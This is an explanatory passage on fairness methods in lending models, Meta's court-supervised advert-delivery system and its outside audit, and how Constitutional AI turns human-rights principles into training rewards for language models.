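One player picks the rule that makes this quantity smallest. The other raises λ whenever the gap is over the limit and lowers it whenever the gap is under. With the example's limit of 10 points, the first player picks B while λ is a little below 0.6. B's gap is 2 points over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.6, the first player switches to C, whose gap is 8 points under the limit, and λ falls about four times as far as it rises in a round of B. The game settles into roughly four rounds of B for every round of C, which is the 80:20 mixture.

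A real lender has no list of three rules to choose from and must train a new rule in each round. The method does this by turning the penalty into an adjustment to the training loss for each decision. With λ = 0.2 and groups of equal size, approving a local adds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to the loss, and approving an immigrant subtracts 0.4. Refusing a local who would have repaid adds 1 for the error but avoids the 0.4, so the net increase is 0.6. Refusing an immigrant who would have repaid adds 1 and also gives up the 0.4 reduction, so the net increase is 1.4. The adjustments therefore act as new weights on the records, much like those from reweighting.

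| Past borrower | Weight from reweighting | Weight from the penalty at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local who repaid | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| Local who defaulted | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Immigrant who repaid | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Immigrant who defaulted | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The reductions method, by contrast, measures the gap after each round and adjusts the weights, so it can continue until the gap is close to the limit. It needs data on each past borrower's origin, but the finished rules don't have to use origin as an input.

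The method can also enforce equalised odds and many other measures, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those two compare people the rule has selected, and that group changes whenever the rule does.

### Whether to decide by lot

Under the mixture of B and C, two applicants with identical finances could get different answers on the same day. The two rules' error rates differ by 6 points, so they must give different answers for at least 6% of applicants, and the answer those people get depends on which rule is drawn.

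The draw does not discriminate, since every applicant has the same chance of facing either rule. People also accept lotteries for scarce goods such as places at a popular school. But a lottery seems fairest when everyone in it has an equally good claim, and these applicants don't. Where B and C disagree about someone, B is right more often. The lender would judge a fifth of its applicants by a rule it knows is less accurate, to lower an average by two points.

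The draw also creates practical problems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, states in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) that American lenders must give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. If B would have approved someone whom C refused, an accurate explanation would have to mention the draw. Refused applicants could also keep applying until they drew the other rule, unless the lender fixed each person's draw in advance.

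Agarwal and colleagues accept that a single fixed rule is sometimes preferable, even if it is somewhat less accurate or fair. They offer a simpler version of their method that tries many values of λ and returns one rule, and it performed almost as well as the mixture on new data. The invented lender would then have to choose between C and B, which misses the limit by two points. B seems the better choice unless there is a special reason to set the limit at 10 points rather than 12.

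### Adversarial training and separate thresholds

In adversarial training, the team trains a second model to guess from an applicant's loan score whether that person is an immigrant. The loan model's objective becomes

prediction loss − λ × guesser's loss

so the loan model does best when it predicts repayment well and the guesser does badly. If no guesser could do better than chance, the scores would be spread in the same way in both groups, and any cut-off would give equal approval rates. In practice the team can test only the guesser it has trained, and a weak one may miss a pattern that a better one would find.

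The team can also leave the model unchanged and change the decisions, for instance by approving locals who score above 0.7 and immigrants who score above 0.6. This requires no retraining and can bring the gap on past records to zero. However, the lender must know every new applicant's origin. As with separate cut-offs for COMPAS, people with the same score can also get different decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighting, separate thresholds and a method that changes some training labels. They used four datasets, none of them about loans, and tested each model on a quarter of the records, which they had kept out of training. The reductions method generally matched or beat the alternatives. Separate thresholds left no detectable gap, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar gap.

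### Why removing the protected characteristic is not enough

The simplest proposal is to delete origin from the data and train as usual. Suppose the lender's staff used to give payment extensions to locals more readily than to immigrants. As a result, immigrants' recorded repayment rate is 10 percentage points lower than that of locals with the same credit history.

| | Locals | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
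| Long credit history | 80 people, 90% repaid | 20 people, 80% repaid |
| Short credit history | 20 people, 80% repaid | 80 people, 70% repaid |

A model that isn't given people's origin learns that 88% of those with a long credit history repay, compared with 72% of those with a short one. This gap is 16 points overall but only 10 within each group. The model has turned part of the staff's unequal treatment into a penalty for a short credit history, and immigrants' average score ends up 9.6 points below that of locals.

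If the team keeps origin in the training data, the model can separate the 10 points due to credit history from the 10 due to origin. The team can then drop the origin term from the finished model, which cuts the difference in average scores to 6 points. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, argues on similar grounds that training needs the protected characteristic to measure how much of an inequality is justifiable.

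The remaining 6 points may still be unjustified. For example, an immigrant may have repaid loans for twenty years in a country whose records the lender never sees.

### Individual and causal fairness

Group measures compare averages, so they can miss unfairness within a group. The lender could achieve demographic parity by judging locals carefully and approving immigrants at random at the same rate, but many reliable immigrants would then lose out to unreliable ones.

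Individual fairness rules this out by requiring similar people to get similar treatment. If s(x) is the score of applicant x and d(x, y) measures how different two applicants are in ways that matter for lending, the condition is

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of applicants. The hard part is choosing d. If it treats a short credit history as a large difference, a rule can satisfy the condition and still have rule A's 30-point gap. If it ignores credit history, the lender loses useful information about who will repay. The condition also favours lotteries in one respect. A cut-off of 0.7 separates two people who score 0.699 and 0.701, whereas a lender that let the chance of approval rise gradually with the score would treat them almost alike.

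Developers can pursue individual and group fairness at once, but the trade-offs are unclear. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of methods that combine the two, found only one study that systematically measured the trade-offs between the fairness goals, accuracy and the computation required.

Causal fairness compares a decision with the one the same person would have received in another group. In the loan example, a decision is counterfactually fair if the applicant would still have received it had they been born locally, with all the effects that would have had on their life. An immigrant who arrived three years ago might have a three-year credit history. Žliobaitė's twin test changes the applicant's origin but not their credit history, so a rule based on credit history passes. The counterfactual test also changes the history, perhaps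 to twelve years, so the same rule may fail.

This gets closer to the complaint an immigrant might make. But nobody can observe the twelve years, so the result depends on the analyst's assumptions about cause and effect. One analyst might assume twelve years and another six, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same loan.

### The cost in accuracy and performance on new data

The jump from 10% to 18% error in the invented example is larger than most published tests suggest. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, almost all the methods greatly reduced the gap with little effect on accuracy, although accuracy fell more on Dutch census data. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that its method brought a fairness gap close to zero on American income data, with about 1% less accuracy than the best competing methods. On the COMPAS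 data, the method's accuracy was within 0.003 of the best.

These figures measure accuracy against the recorded labels. When the labels reflect unequal treatment, as with the staff who gave locals more time to pay, a fairer model will look less accurate even if it judges applicants better. The figures can therefore overstate the loss of accuracy as well as understate it.

A small gap in training may also widen on new applicants. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found that neural networks are prone to this, and that the extent depends on the data and the training method. The risk is greater for small groups. An approval rate of 50% measured on 10,000 locals has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the same rate measured on 100 immigrants has a margin of about ten. A team that met a two-point limit on those records would know very little about the gap among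 future applicants. The guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues proved for their method also weaken as a group gets smaller.

Even a large dataset can't protect against a change in who applies. Such a change probably contributed to Smart Check's failure. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests methods by changing each group's share of the population after training. One method, Shifty, is designed to return no model if it can't find one that passes its fairness test. In some settings, it returned none in up to five of ten runs. Getting no model is inconvenient for a lender, but it does less harm than using one whose fairness guarantee fails on real applicants.

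There is still no widely accepted way to train neural networks under constraints, according to *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark uses US census data to compare three algorithms that researchers had proposed but never implemented.

### Levelling down

A gap of two points doesn't show how many people in either group get a loan. Suppose rule A approves 70% of locals and 40% of immigrants. The lender could reach rule C's gap in several ways.

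| | Locals approved | Immigrants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Only immigrants gain | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Same number of loans | 56% | 54% | 2 points |
| Only locals lose | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| Both groups lose | 35% | 33% | 2 points |

The penalty λ × gap is identical in the last four rows, so the choice among them depends only on error. If refusing more locals causes fewer errors than approving more immigrants, training will favour refusing locals.

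The last two rows are examples of levelling down, in which equality makes at least one group worse off and no group better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods encourage it because they measure only the difference between groups. They consider it rarely justified, since it harms people without helping the disadvantaged groups that fairness research set out to help. Their objection does not cover every loss to the better-off group. A lender with a fixed sum to lend can approve more immigrants only by approving fewer locals, as in the "same number of loans" row.

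Both groups can lose when the same rule applies to everyone. To shrink the gap, training might drop an input that identifies reliable borrowers in both groups, and the lender would then have to be more cautious with all of them. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), by Hu and Chen, examines whether fairness constraints improve the welfare of disadvantaged groups. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), Hu and Chen showed that tightening a constraint can make both groups worse off.

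In a simulation of online advertising, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness constraint could lead a platform to show an important advert to fewer men without showing it to more women. One remedy is to also require the platform to keep the total number of showings the same. In the simulation, this meant that at least one group had to benefit.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group in place of an equal one. A toolkit called *OxonFair* (2024) lets developers train this way. For the lender, the objective might be

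minimise error subject to rₖ ≥ 70% for every group k

where rₖ is the share of reliable applicants in group k whom the rule approves. Using reliable applicants matters, because a minimum approval rate for all applicants could push the lender into making loans that people can't repay. The weakness of a minimum is that a rule could approve 71% of reliable immigrants and 95% of reliable locals and still pass. Non-discrimination law compares people with one another, so the lender would still have to justify the difference.

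### The search for a less discriminatory loan model

Lenders can sometimes reduce a gap with almost no loss of accuracy, because many different models can predict repayment about equally well. American lawyers use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for a model that does the same job with less disparity. Looking for one is the third step of a disparate impact case.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders do this. Most described a method called drop-one, in which the team removes one input, retrains the model and checks the gap, then repeats this for every input. A few lenders instead build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best.

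Lenders seldom include the gap in the training objective, because many fear that using race in training would count as disparate treatment. They often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and keep even those estimates from the people who build the models. One engineer told the researchers that model builders would learn that they had to change a model but wouldn't see the analysis that showed what was wrong.

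In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had found racial disparities at several unnamed credit card lenders. The lenders' models contributed to worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. The examiners used free, publicly available debiasing software to look for alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for such models themselves, and the lenders began setting up ways to do so. The report gives no figures for the disparities or the accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how good the alternatives were.

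On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Until 2017, one of Earnest's models had used the average loan default rate at the college each applicant attended. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied breaking the law. The settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires Earnest to stop using that input and to test its lending models every year, but does not explicitly require it to search for less discriminatory models.

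### How equal the accuracy has to be

An alternative model usually does slightly worse on the lender's chosen measure, because the lender optimized the original for it. How much worse is acceptable was the main dispute in the monitoring of Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart had agreed to independent monitoring, led by the law firm Relman Colfax, after campaigners objected to its use of education data. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports lower approval rates for Black applicants and an alternative model that would probably have reduced the difference. Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to accept any fairer model whose performance fell within the original's margin of error, while Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly.

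The two tests can give different answers. Suppose the invented lender tests rule A on 3,000 people and counts 300 errors, or 10%, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 11.1%. A fourth rule, D, has a 20-point gap and makes 330 errors, or 11%, so it passes the monitor's test. But D differs from A on only 150 people, correcting 60 of A's errors and making 90 new ones. A split that uneven would be unlikely if the rules were equally accurate, so D fails the direct comparison.

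The direct comparison is better for testing whether D is less accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the loss matters in practice. Relman Colfax points out that some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, and such a lender would struggle to argue that a smaller drop rules out a fairer model. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The two sides never agreed, though Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations. It also said it had begun using adversarial training to search for fairer models when a group's approval rate fell below four-fifths of the comparison group's.

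A company also has to decide when to stop looking, since another search might always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a way for a company to show that it has searched enough. Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, add that comparing two models requires data that was not used to build either one. A rule designed with hindsight can do well on the old records merely by fitting their quirks, and then do badly on new applicants. They conclude that no formula can fully define a less discriminatory model, and that courts will also need a standard of reasonableness.

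Whether lenders keep searching may depend more on regulators than on better methods. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said they worried more about routine inspections than about lawsuits, and one said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering disparate impact, which the new rule can't change. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that civil rights groups are challenging the rule in court.

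## How Meta changed its advert delivery under a discrimination settlement

In 2022, the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for discrimination in how it delivered housing adverts. Under the settlement, Meta built a system that brings the sex and race of the people who see an advert closer to those of the audience the advertiser chose. Outside tests found that the system meets its own measure of fairness, but that fewer people see each advert.

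### How an auction can skew who sees an advert

On Facebook, the advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Meta's software picks which members of that audience see the advert. Each time there is space for an advert on someone's screen, the software holds an instant auction among all the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

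total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score rates the advert's content, including its picture and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget and leave the individual bids to Meta's software.

Suppose a letting agent advertises flats to every adult in a city, with a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05. The software predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. The advert's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a woman and 0.15 for a man. If the best rival advert's total value is always 0.20, every woman sees the agent's advert and no man does, although the agent chose to advertise to both. In practice, the best rival's total value varies between auctions, so the skew is usually less extreme.

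Delivery can also be skewed when men and women are equally likely to click on an advert. If shops pay heavily to reach women, the highest-scoring competing advert might score 0.30 for women and 0.10 for men. An advert that scores 0.20 for everyone would then reach only men.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) found that market effects and Meta's predictions of relevance both skewed who saw adverts on Facebook. An advert's budget and content each significantly affected the skew. Real job and housing adverts reached audiences skewed by sex and race, even when the targeting was neutral.

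### The settlement

In 2019 Meta settled with civil rights organisations and limited how advertisers could target housing, job and credit adverts. These limits did not change the advert auction. Meta has acknowledged that even without targeting options such as gender or age, people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an advert.

The federal housing department had filed its own complaint in 2018, and the Justice Department sued Meta over it on 21 June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the lawsuit as the government's first over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The Justice Department alleged that Meta discriminated by letting advertisers include or exclude people based on protected characteristics, by finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers,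 and by deciding who in the chosen audience saw the advert.

Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice filed their *Settlement Agreement* (2022) on the same day as the lawsuit, and the court approved it on 27 June. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to stop targeting housing adverts with its tool for finding similar users, and to develop what became the Variance Reduction System.

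### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares the people who see an advert with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Both measurements count impressions (individual showings of an advert), so someone who sees an advert five times counts five times. In an invented example, the letting agent's audience contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

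| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions from all adverts in the past 30 days | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Eligible ratio | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Impressions from the agent's advert so far | 1,500 | 500 |
| Delivery ratio | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.75| + |0.40 − 0.25|) = 0.15

Bringing the variance to zero would mean moving 300 of the advert's 2,000 impressions (15%) from women to men. The target is 60:40 even though the audience has equal numbers of women and men, because the women saw more adverts of every kind. The system is therefore not designed to give each person an equal chance of seeing the advert. A group that spends less time on Facebook will get fewer impressions even when the variance is zero.

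The system calculates the variance for race separately from the variance for sex, using four racial groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other). Disparities between groups defined by both race and sex can therefore go unmeasured. If the eligible audience is split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the system could show the advert only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers, and both variances would be zero.

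Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate their race. It calculates the probability of each race from a person's surname and postcode, then assigns the most probable one if its probability reaches 50%. Mistakes in these estimates can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, 70% of impressions go to white users, and the method mislabels one person in five in each group. The measured white share will be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, so the system will measure a variance of 12% when the true variance is 20%.

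Meta then adds random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy, and the system uses these altered counts to steer delivery. An error of 30 impressions changes a group's share by about 10 percentage points if the advert has had 300 impressions, but by 0.03 points if it has had 100,000. Meta has not disclosed how much noise it adds or how often. Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is needed, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate of race with a public formula.

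In the last step, a separate model trained on past data raises or lowers the bid for each person who might see the advert, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of that person. In the auction example, multiplying the bid for a man by 1.6 gives a total value of 10 × 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, which beats the rival's 0.20. Multiplying the bid for a woman by 0.7 gives 0.19, which loses. Either change brings the delivery ratio closer to the target, but only the first shows the flats to more men.

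This bid model does not receive anyone's sex or race directly, but the numerical summary must still contain some information related to them, or the model could not shift impressions between groups. Like the reductions method for loans, the process repeatedly measures a gap and adjusts a weight in response. Meta made equal treatment part of the bid model's learning objective, but the model that predicts clicks can keep making the same skewed predictions.

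### The compliance targets

The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court in a letter that Meta and the government had agreed in January 2023 on how many adverts had to stay within a given variance. The table gives the first and final targets for housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions in the United States.

| Share of adverts that must meet the limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
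|---|---|---|
| Sex: variance of at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Sex: variance of at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race: variance of at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race: variance of at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

For adverts with at least 300 impressions, the final targets at the 10% limit were slightly lower (90.2% for sex and 80.1% for race).

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check the results every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays it for the work. Writing for Meta, Austin (2023) reported in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the second review had verified that the system met the standards.

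These reviews were limited. For a 2024 report, Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and got the same results as Meta. This confirmed the arithmetic but would not have revealed an error in the totals. Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no information about what advertisers paid.

### What the outside audit found

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton University and the University of Southern California, bought adverts as ordinary customers and ran each one twice, with the system on and with it off. They could not run real housing adverts with it off, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and the label switches the system on. Instead they used adverts for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing. The six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They expected the hair product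 advert to skew towards Black women and the golf advert towards white men.

The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list people's race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an advert, but not their race. The researchers included only Black people from some regions and only white people from others, so they could tell each viewer's race from the region. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

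The 36 paired experiments tested six adverts on three audiences each, for race and for sex. Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance for sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

One step in this calculation is partly circular. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the adverts that ran with the system on. If the system had steered every advert towards the same wrong ratio, the variance would still have looked small. However, Imana and colleagues checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. The matched accounts were 43% Black, compared with an estimate of 42%, and 45% male, the same as the estimate, so a large error is unlikely.

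With the system on, each advert reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Some extra cost is expected when one group is more expensive to reach. If an impression costs 1 cent for a woman and 2 cents for a man, $20 buys 2,000 impressions if all of them go to women, but only about 1,333 if half go to men. Advertisers pay this extra cost without seeing it, because Meta does not report how the system changes bids or prices.

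Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it had much less effect. The researchers ran the hair product advert under each label, with three audiences.

| Label on the hair product advert | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| None (system off) | 60–65% |

When the advert was labelled as a job or credit advert, the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing adverts. The test used only one advert, so it does not show the average variance for real job adverts. The settlement sets no targets for job or credit adverts, and Meta has not published its own, so it is hard to say whether the system is failing or working as Meta intended.

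### Weaknesses in the targets

The audit also examined how unevenly an advert could reach men and women while Meta still met the targets. Suppose the eligible ratio for an advert for a flat is half men and half women. If the system shows the advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen it. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people an advert reaches instead of its impressions.

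The targets also give every advert the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Since only 81% of adverts have to meet the 10% limit for race, Meta could leave out the largest 19%. To estimate the effect, the researchers used public data on about 33,000 political adverts from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempted large campaigns, and housing adverts may vary less in size than political ones. The researchers recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would prevent such an exemption.

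The third weakness is levelling down, since Meta can meet the targets by showing an advert to fewer people. The paired tests suggest this can happen in practice. In four of the six tests of the hair product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it when the system was on. In a fifth, far fewer people in one group saw it, and the other group did not gain enough viewers to make up for the loss. These were small campaigns for a single product, so they cannot be used to estimate how often housing adverts reach fewer people in both groups. Forbidding the system to reduce an advert's total impressions would help, as it did in the simulation of online advertising described earlier.

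In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system covers only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination based on religion, disability, national origin and family status, so the system does not help, for example, a disabled person to whom Meta never shows adverts for suitable flats.

### Splitting the budget

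Imana and colleagues tested a simpler approach, dividing $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, making 36 such comparisons with the same six adverts. Splitting the budget reached more people at a lower cost per person in the vast majority of comparisons, and this held for Black, white, male and female users. At least part of the extra cost of Meta's system is therefore avoidable.

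The researchers point out that equal budgets do not guarantee equal delivery. At the invented prices above, $10 for each sex would buy 1,000 impressions for women and 500 for men. The total of 1,500 is more than the 1,333 impressions that the same $20 would buy with equal delivery, but the variance against a 50:50 target would be about 17%, well over the settlement's limit. Meta could correct this by spending more on the group that costs more to reach.

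Most advertisers could not split a budget this way themselves, because they do not know the race of their audience and Meta does not let them target housing adverts by race. Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes, but the legal risk might be greater. A campaign that Meta aims only at white users looks like the kind of targeting the government sued over, even if an equal campaign for Black users runs at the same time. Meta's present system avoids that appearance by working with totals.

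Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit adverts. This would remove the skew from predicted clicks, at least for people who used the option, but not the skew from rival advertisers' bids.

### The Dutch decision on job adverts

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had ruled on the Breeze dating app, decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Facebook users in the Netherlands. The complaint came from Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation.

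Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs in several countries, including the Netherlands and France, in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the adverts for jobs that men typically do, such as mechanic, went to men, while 78.6% of the adverts for jobs such as preschool teacher went to women. A mostly male or mostly female user base could not explain both figures, because it would have skewed both sets of adverts towards the same gender.

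The Institute held that these tests were enough to presume indirect discrimination, so Meta had to disprove it. Meta accepted that its algorithm could use data on gender and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, Meta failed to rebut the presumption. The Free University in Amsterdam had rebutted a similar presumption by producing test results for its exam software.

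Meta has said publicly that it does not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender, and that it works with academics and human rights groups on fairness. The ban on targeting does not answer the complaint, which was about how the algorithm selected who saw an advert after the advertiser had set its targeting. A stronger defence would be that users see the jobs they are most likely to want, and that if few women click on adverts for mechanics, showing them to women wastes the employer's money. But women who do want the job are then less likely to hear about it because of what other women click on, and the algorithm receives fewer clicks that could correct its predictions.

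The Institute said Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them, but it did not set a numerical target like those in the American settlement. The duty is broader than the American targets, which apply only to housing adverts shown in the United States, but it is harder to check. The decision was not binding. Both complainants said afterwards that they were considering their next steps and were open to working with Meta on a fairer system.

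### The end of court oversight

The American settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. The government and Meta could have asked the judge to change the date, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no such request and no entries since January 2023. Unless the judge changed the date later, Meta's duty under the settlement to run the system and meet the targets ended that day. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system, or to what standard.

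The record of compliance is also incomplete. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reviews, the latest from October 2024 with an update that December. Reviews were due every four months, which meant about five more before the settlement expired. The page dates from January 2025, so it does not show whether Meta passed them.

Some of the older restrictions remained after the expiry date. On 9 July 2026 ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Meta still required American advertisers to label housing, job and financial adverts and limited their targeting options. These rules govern what advertisers may choose, as the 2019 changes did, but do not guarantee that the auction will deliver adverts evenly.

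The government had also promised not to sue Meta again over the same allegations while the settlement lasted. The government is now free to sue over later conduct, though its retreat from disparate-impact claims makes that unlikely. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, and private groups can sue to enforce it, as the National Fair Housing Alliance did against Facebook in 2018.

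## Training language models on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Respect for rights in a chatbot's answers is harder to measure than uneven advert delivery, which Meta could measure by counting impressions. Developers who want a language model to respect rights therefore usually have a second model judge its answers against written principles. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR). Researchers have since studied how a human rights standard changes these judgments, how to keep bias out of the training reward based on them, and whether models respect rights when tested.

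### How a principle becomes a reward

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model on a written set of principles called a constitution. In the first stage, the model answers a question, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a judging model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the original model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

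Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write an advert for a flat. Answer A calls the flat "perfect for a couple without children", while answer B describes only the flat. The principle is to choose the less discriminatory response, and the judge favours B with 80% confidence. The reward model gives each answer a score and predicts the judge's choice from d, the score of B minus the score of A:

chance that the judge prefers B = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

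Before training, both answers score 0, so the formula gives 50%. Training moves the scores apart until the difference between them, d, is 1.39, where the formula gives 80% and the loss is lowest. After training on many thousands of comparisons like this one, the reward model can score answers that the judge has never seen.

Reinforcement learning then usually maximises

average reward − β × distance from the original model

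The distance term keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that happens to score well. With two possible answers, the best balance multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(d/β). If the chatbot gave answer B 40% of the time before training, the odds were 2 to 3. With β = 1 the multiplier is 4, so the odds become 8 to 3 and B's share rises to 73%. With β = 2 the multiplier is 2, and B's share rises only to 57%. Training on a principle makes the discriminatory advert rarer without ruling it out, and how much rarer depends partly on β, which the developer chooses, just as the lender chooses λ.

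The judge's choices are the labels that train the reward model, so if the judge overlooks some kind of discrimination, the reward model will learn to overlook it too. A judge that reads one conversation at a time also cannot detect some discrimination. Suppose a hiring chatbot rejects 40% of applicants with typically white names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. Every rejection may come with a plausible reason, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two groups' rejection rates.

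A legal text also changes when a developer turns it into principles. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps, in which a general rule becomes a statement of what the assistant should do, and then an instruction that begins "Choose the response that". A right that people can claim against a state thus becomes a criterion for choosing between two pieces of text.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Before training, positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones did. But the models Kyrychenko and colleagues trained followed the negative principles better. If that holds for rights, it will be easier to train a model to follow a ban on discrimination than a duty to promote equality. Their tests concerned helpfulness and safety in general, so the result may not extend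 to rights.

### Anthropic's constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in May 2023, set out principles for the company's Claude models, drawn from sources including the UDHR, Apple's terms of service and principles from other AI laboratories. One principle, based on Article 1 of the UDHR, favoured the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Another, based on Article 2, favoured the response that is least racist and sexist, and least discriminatory on grounds such as language, religion, opinion, property and birth. A third opposed torture, slavery and cruelty, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic gave 'Claude' a set of written moral values*.

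Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the choice in VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI constitution to promote ethical behavior and development*. He said that principles like those in the UDHR have broad agreement and came out of a participatory process. Anthropic also asked the public directly and turned the replies into a second, experimental constitution of 75 principles, one of which favours the most "fair and impartial" response (Anthropic, 2023).

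During training, the model applied one principle at a time. Kyrychenko and colleagues worked with one constitution that had 58 principles. If each is used equally often, the principle on discrimination applies to fewer than 2% of the comparisons, and it will often be used on conversations about recipes or computer code, where it is irrelevant.

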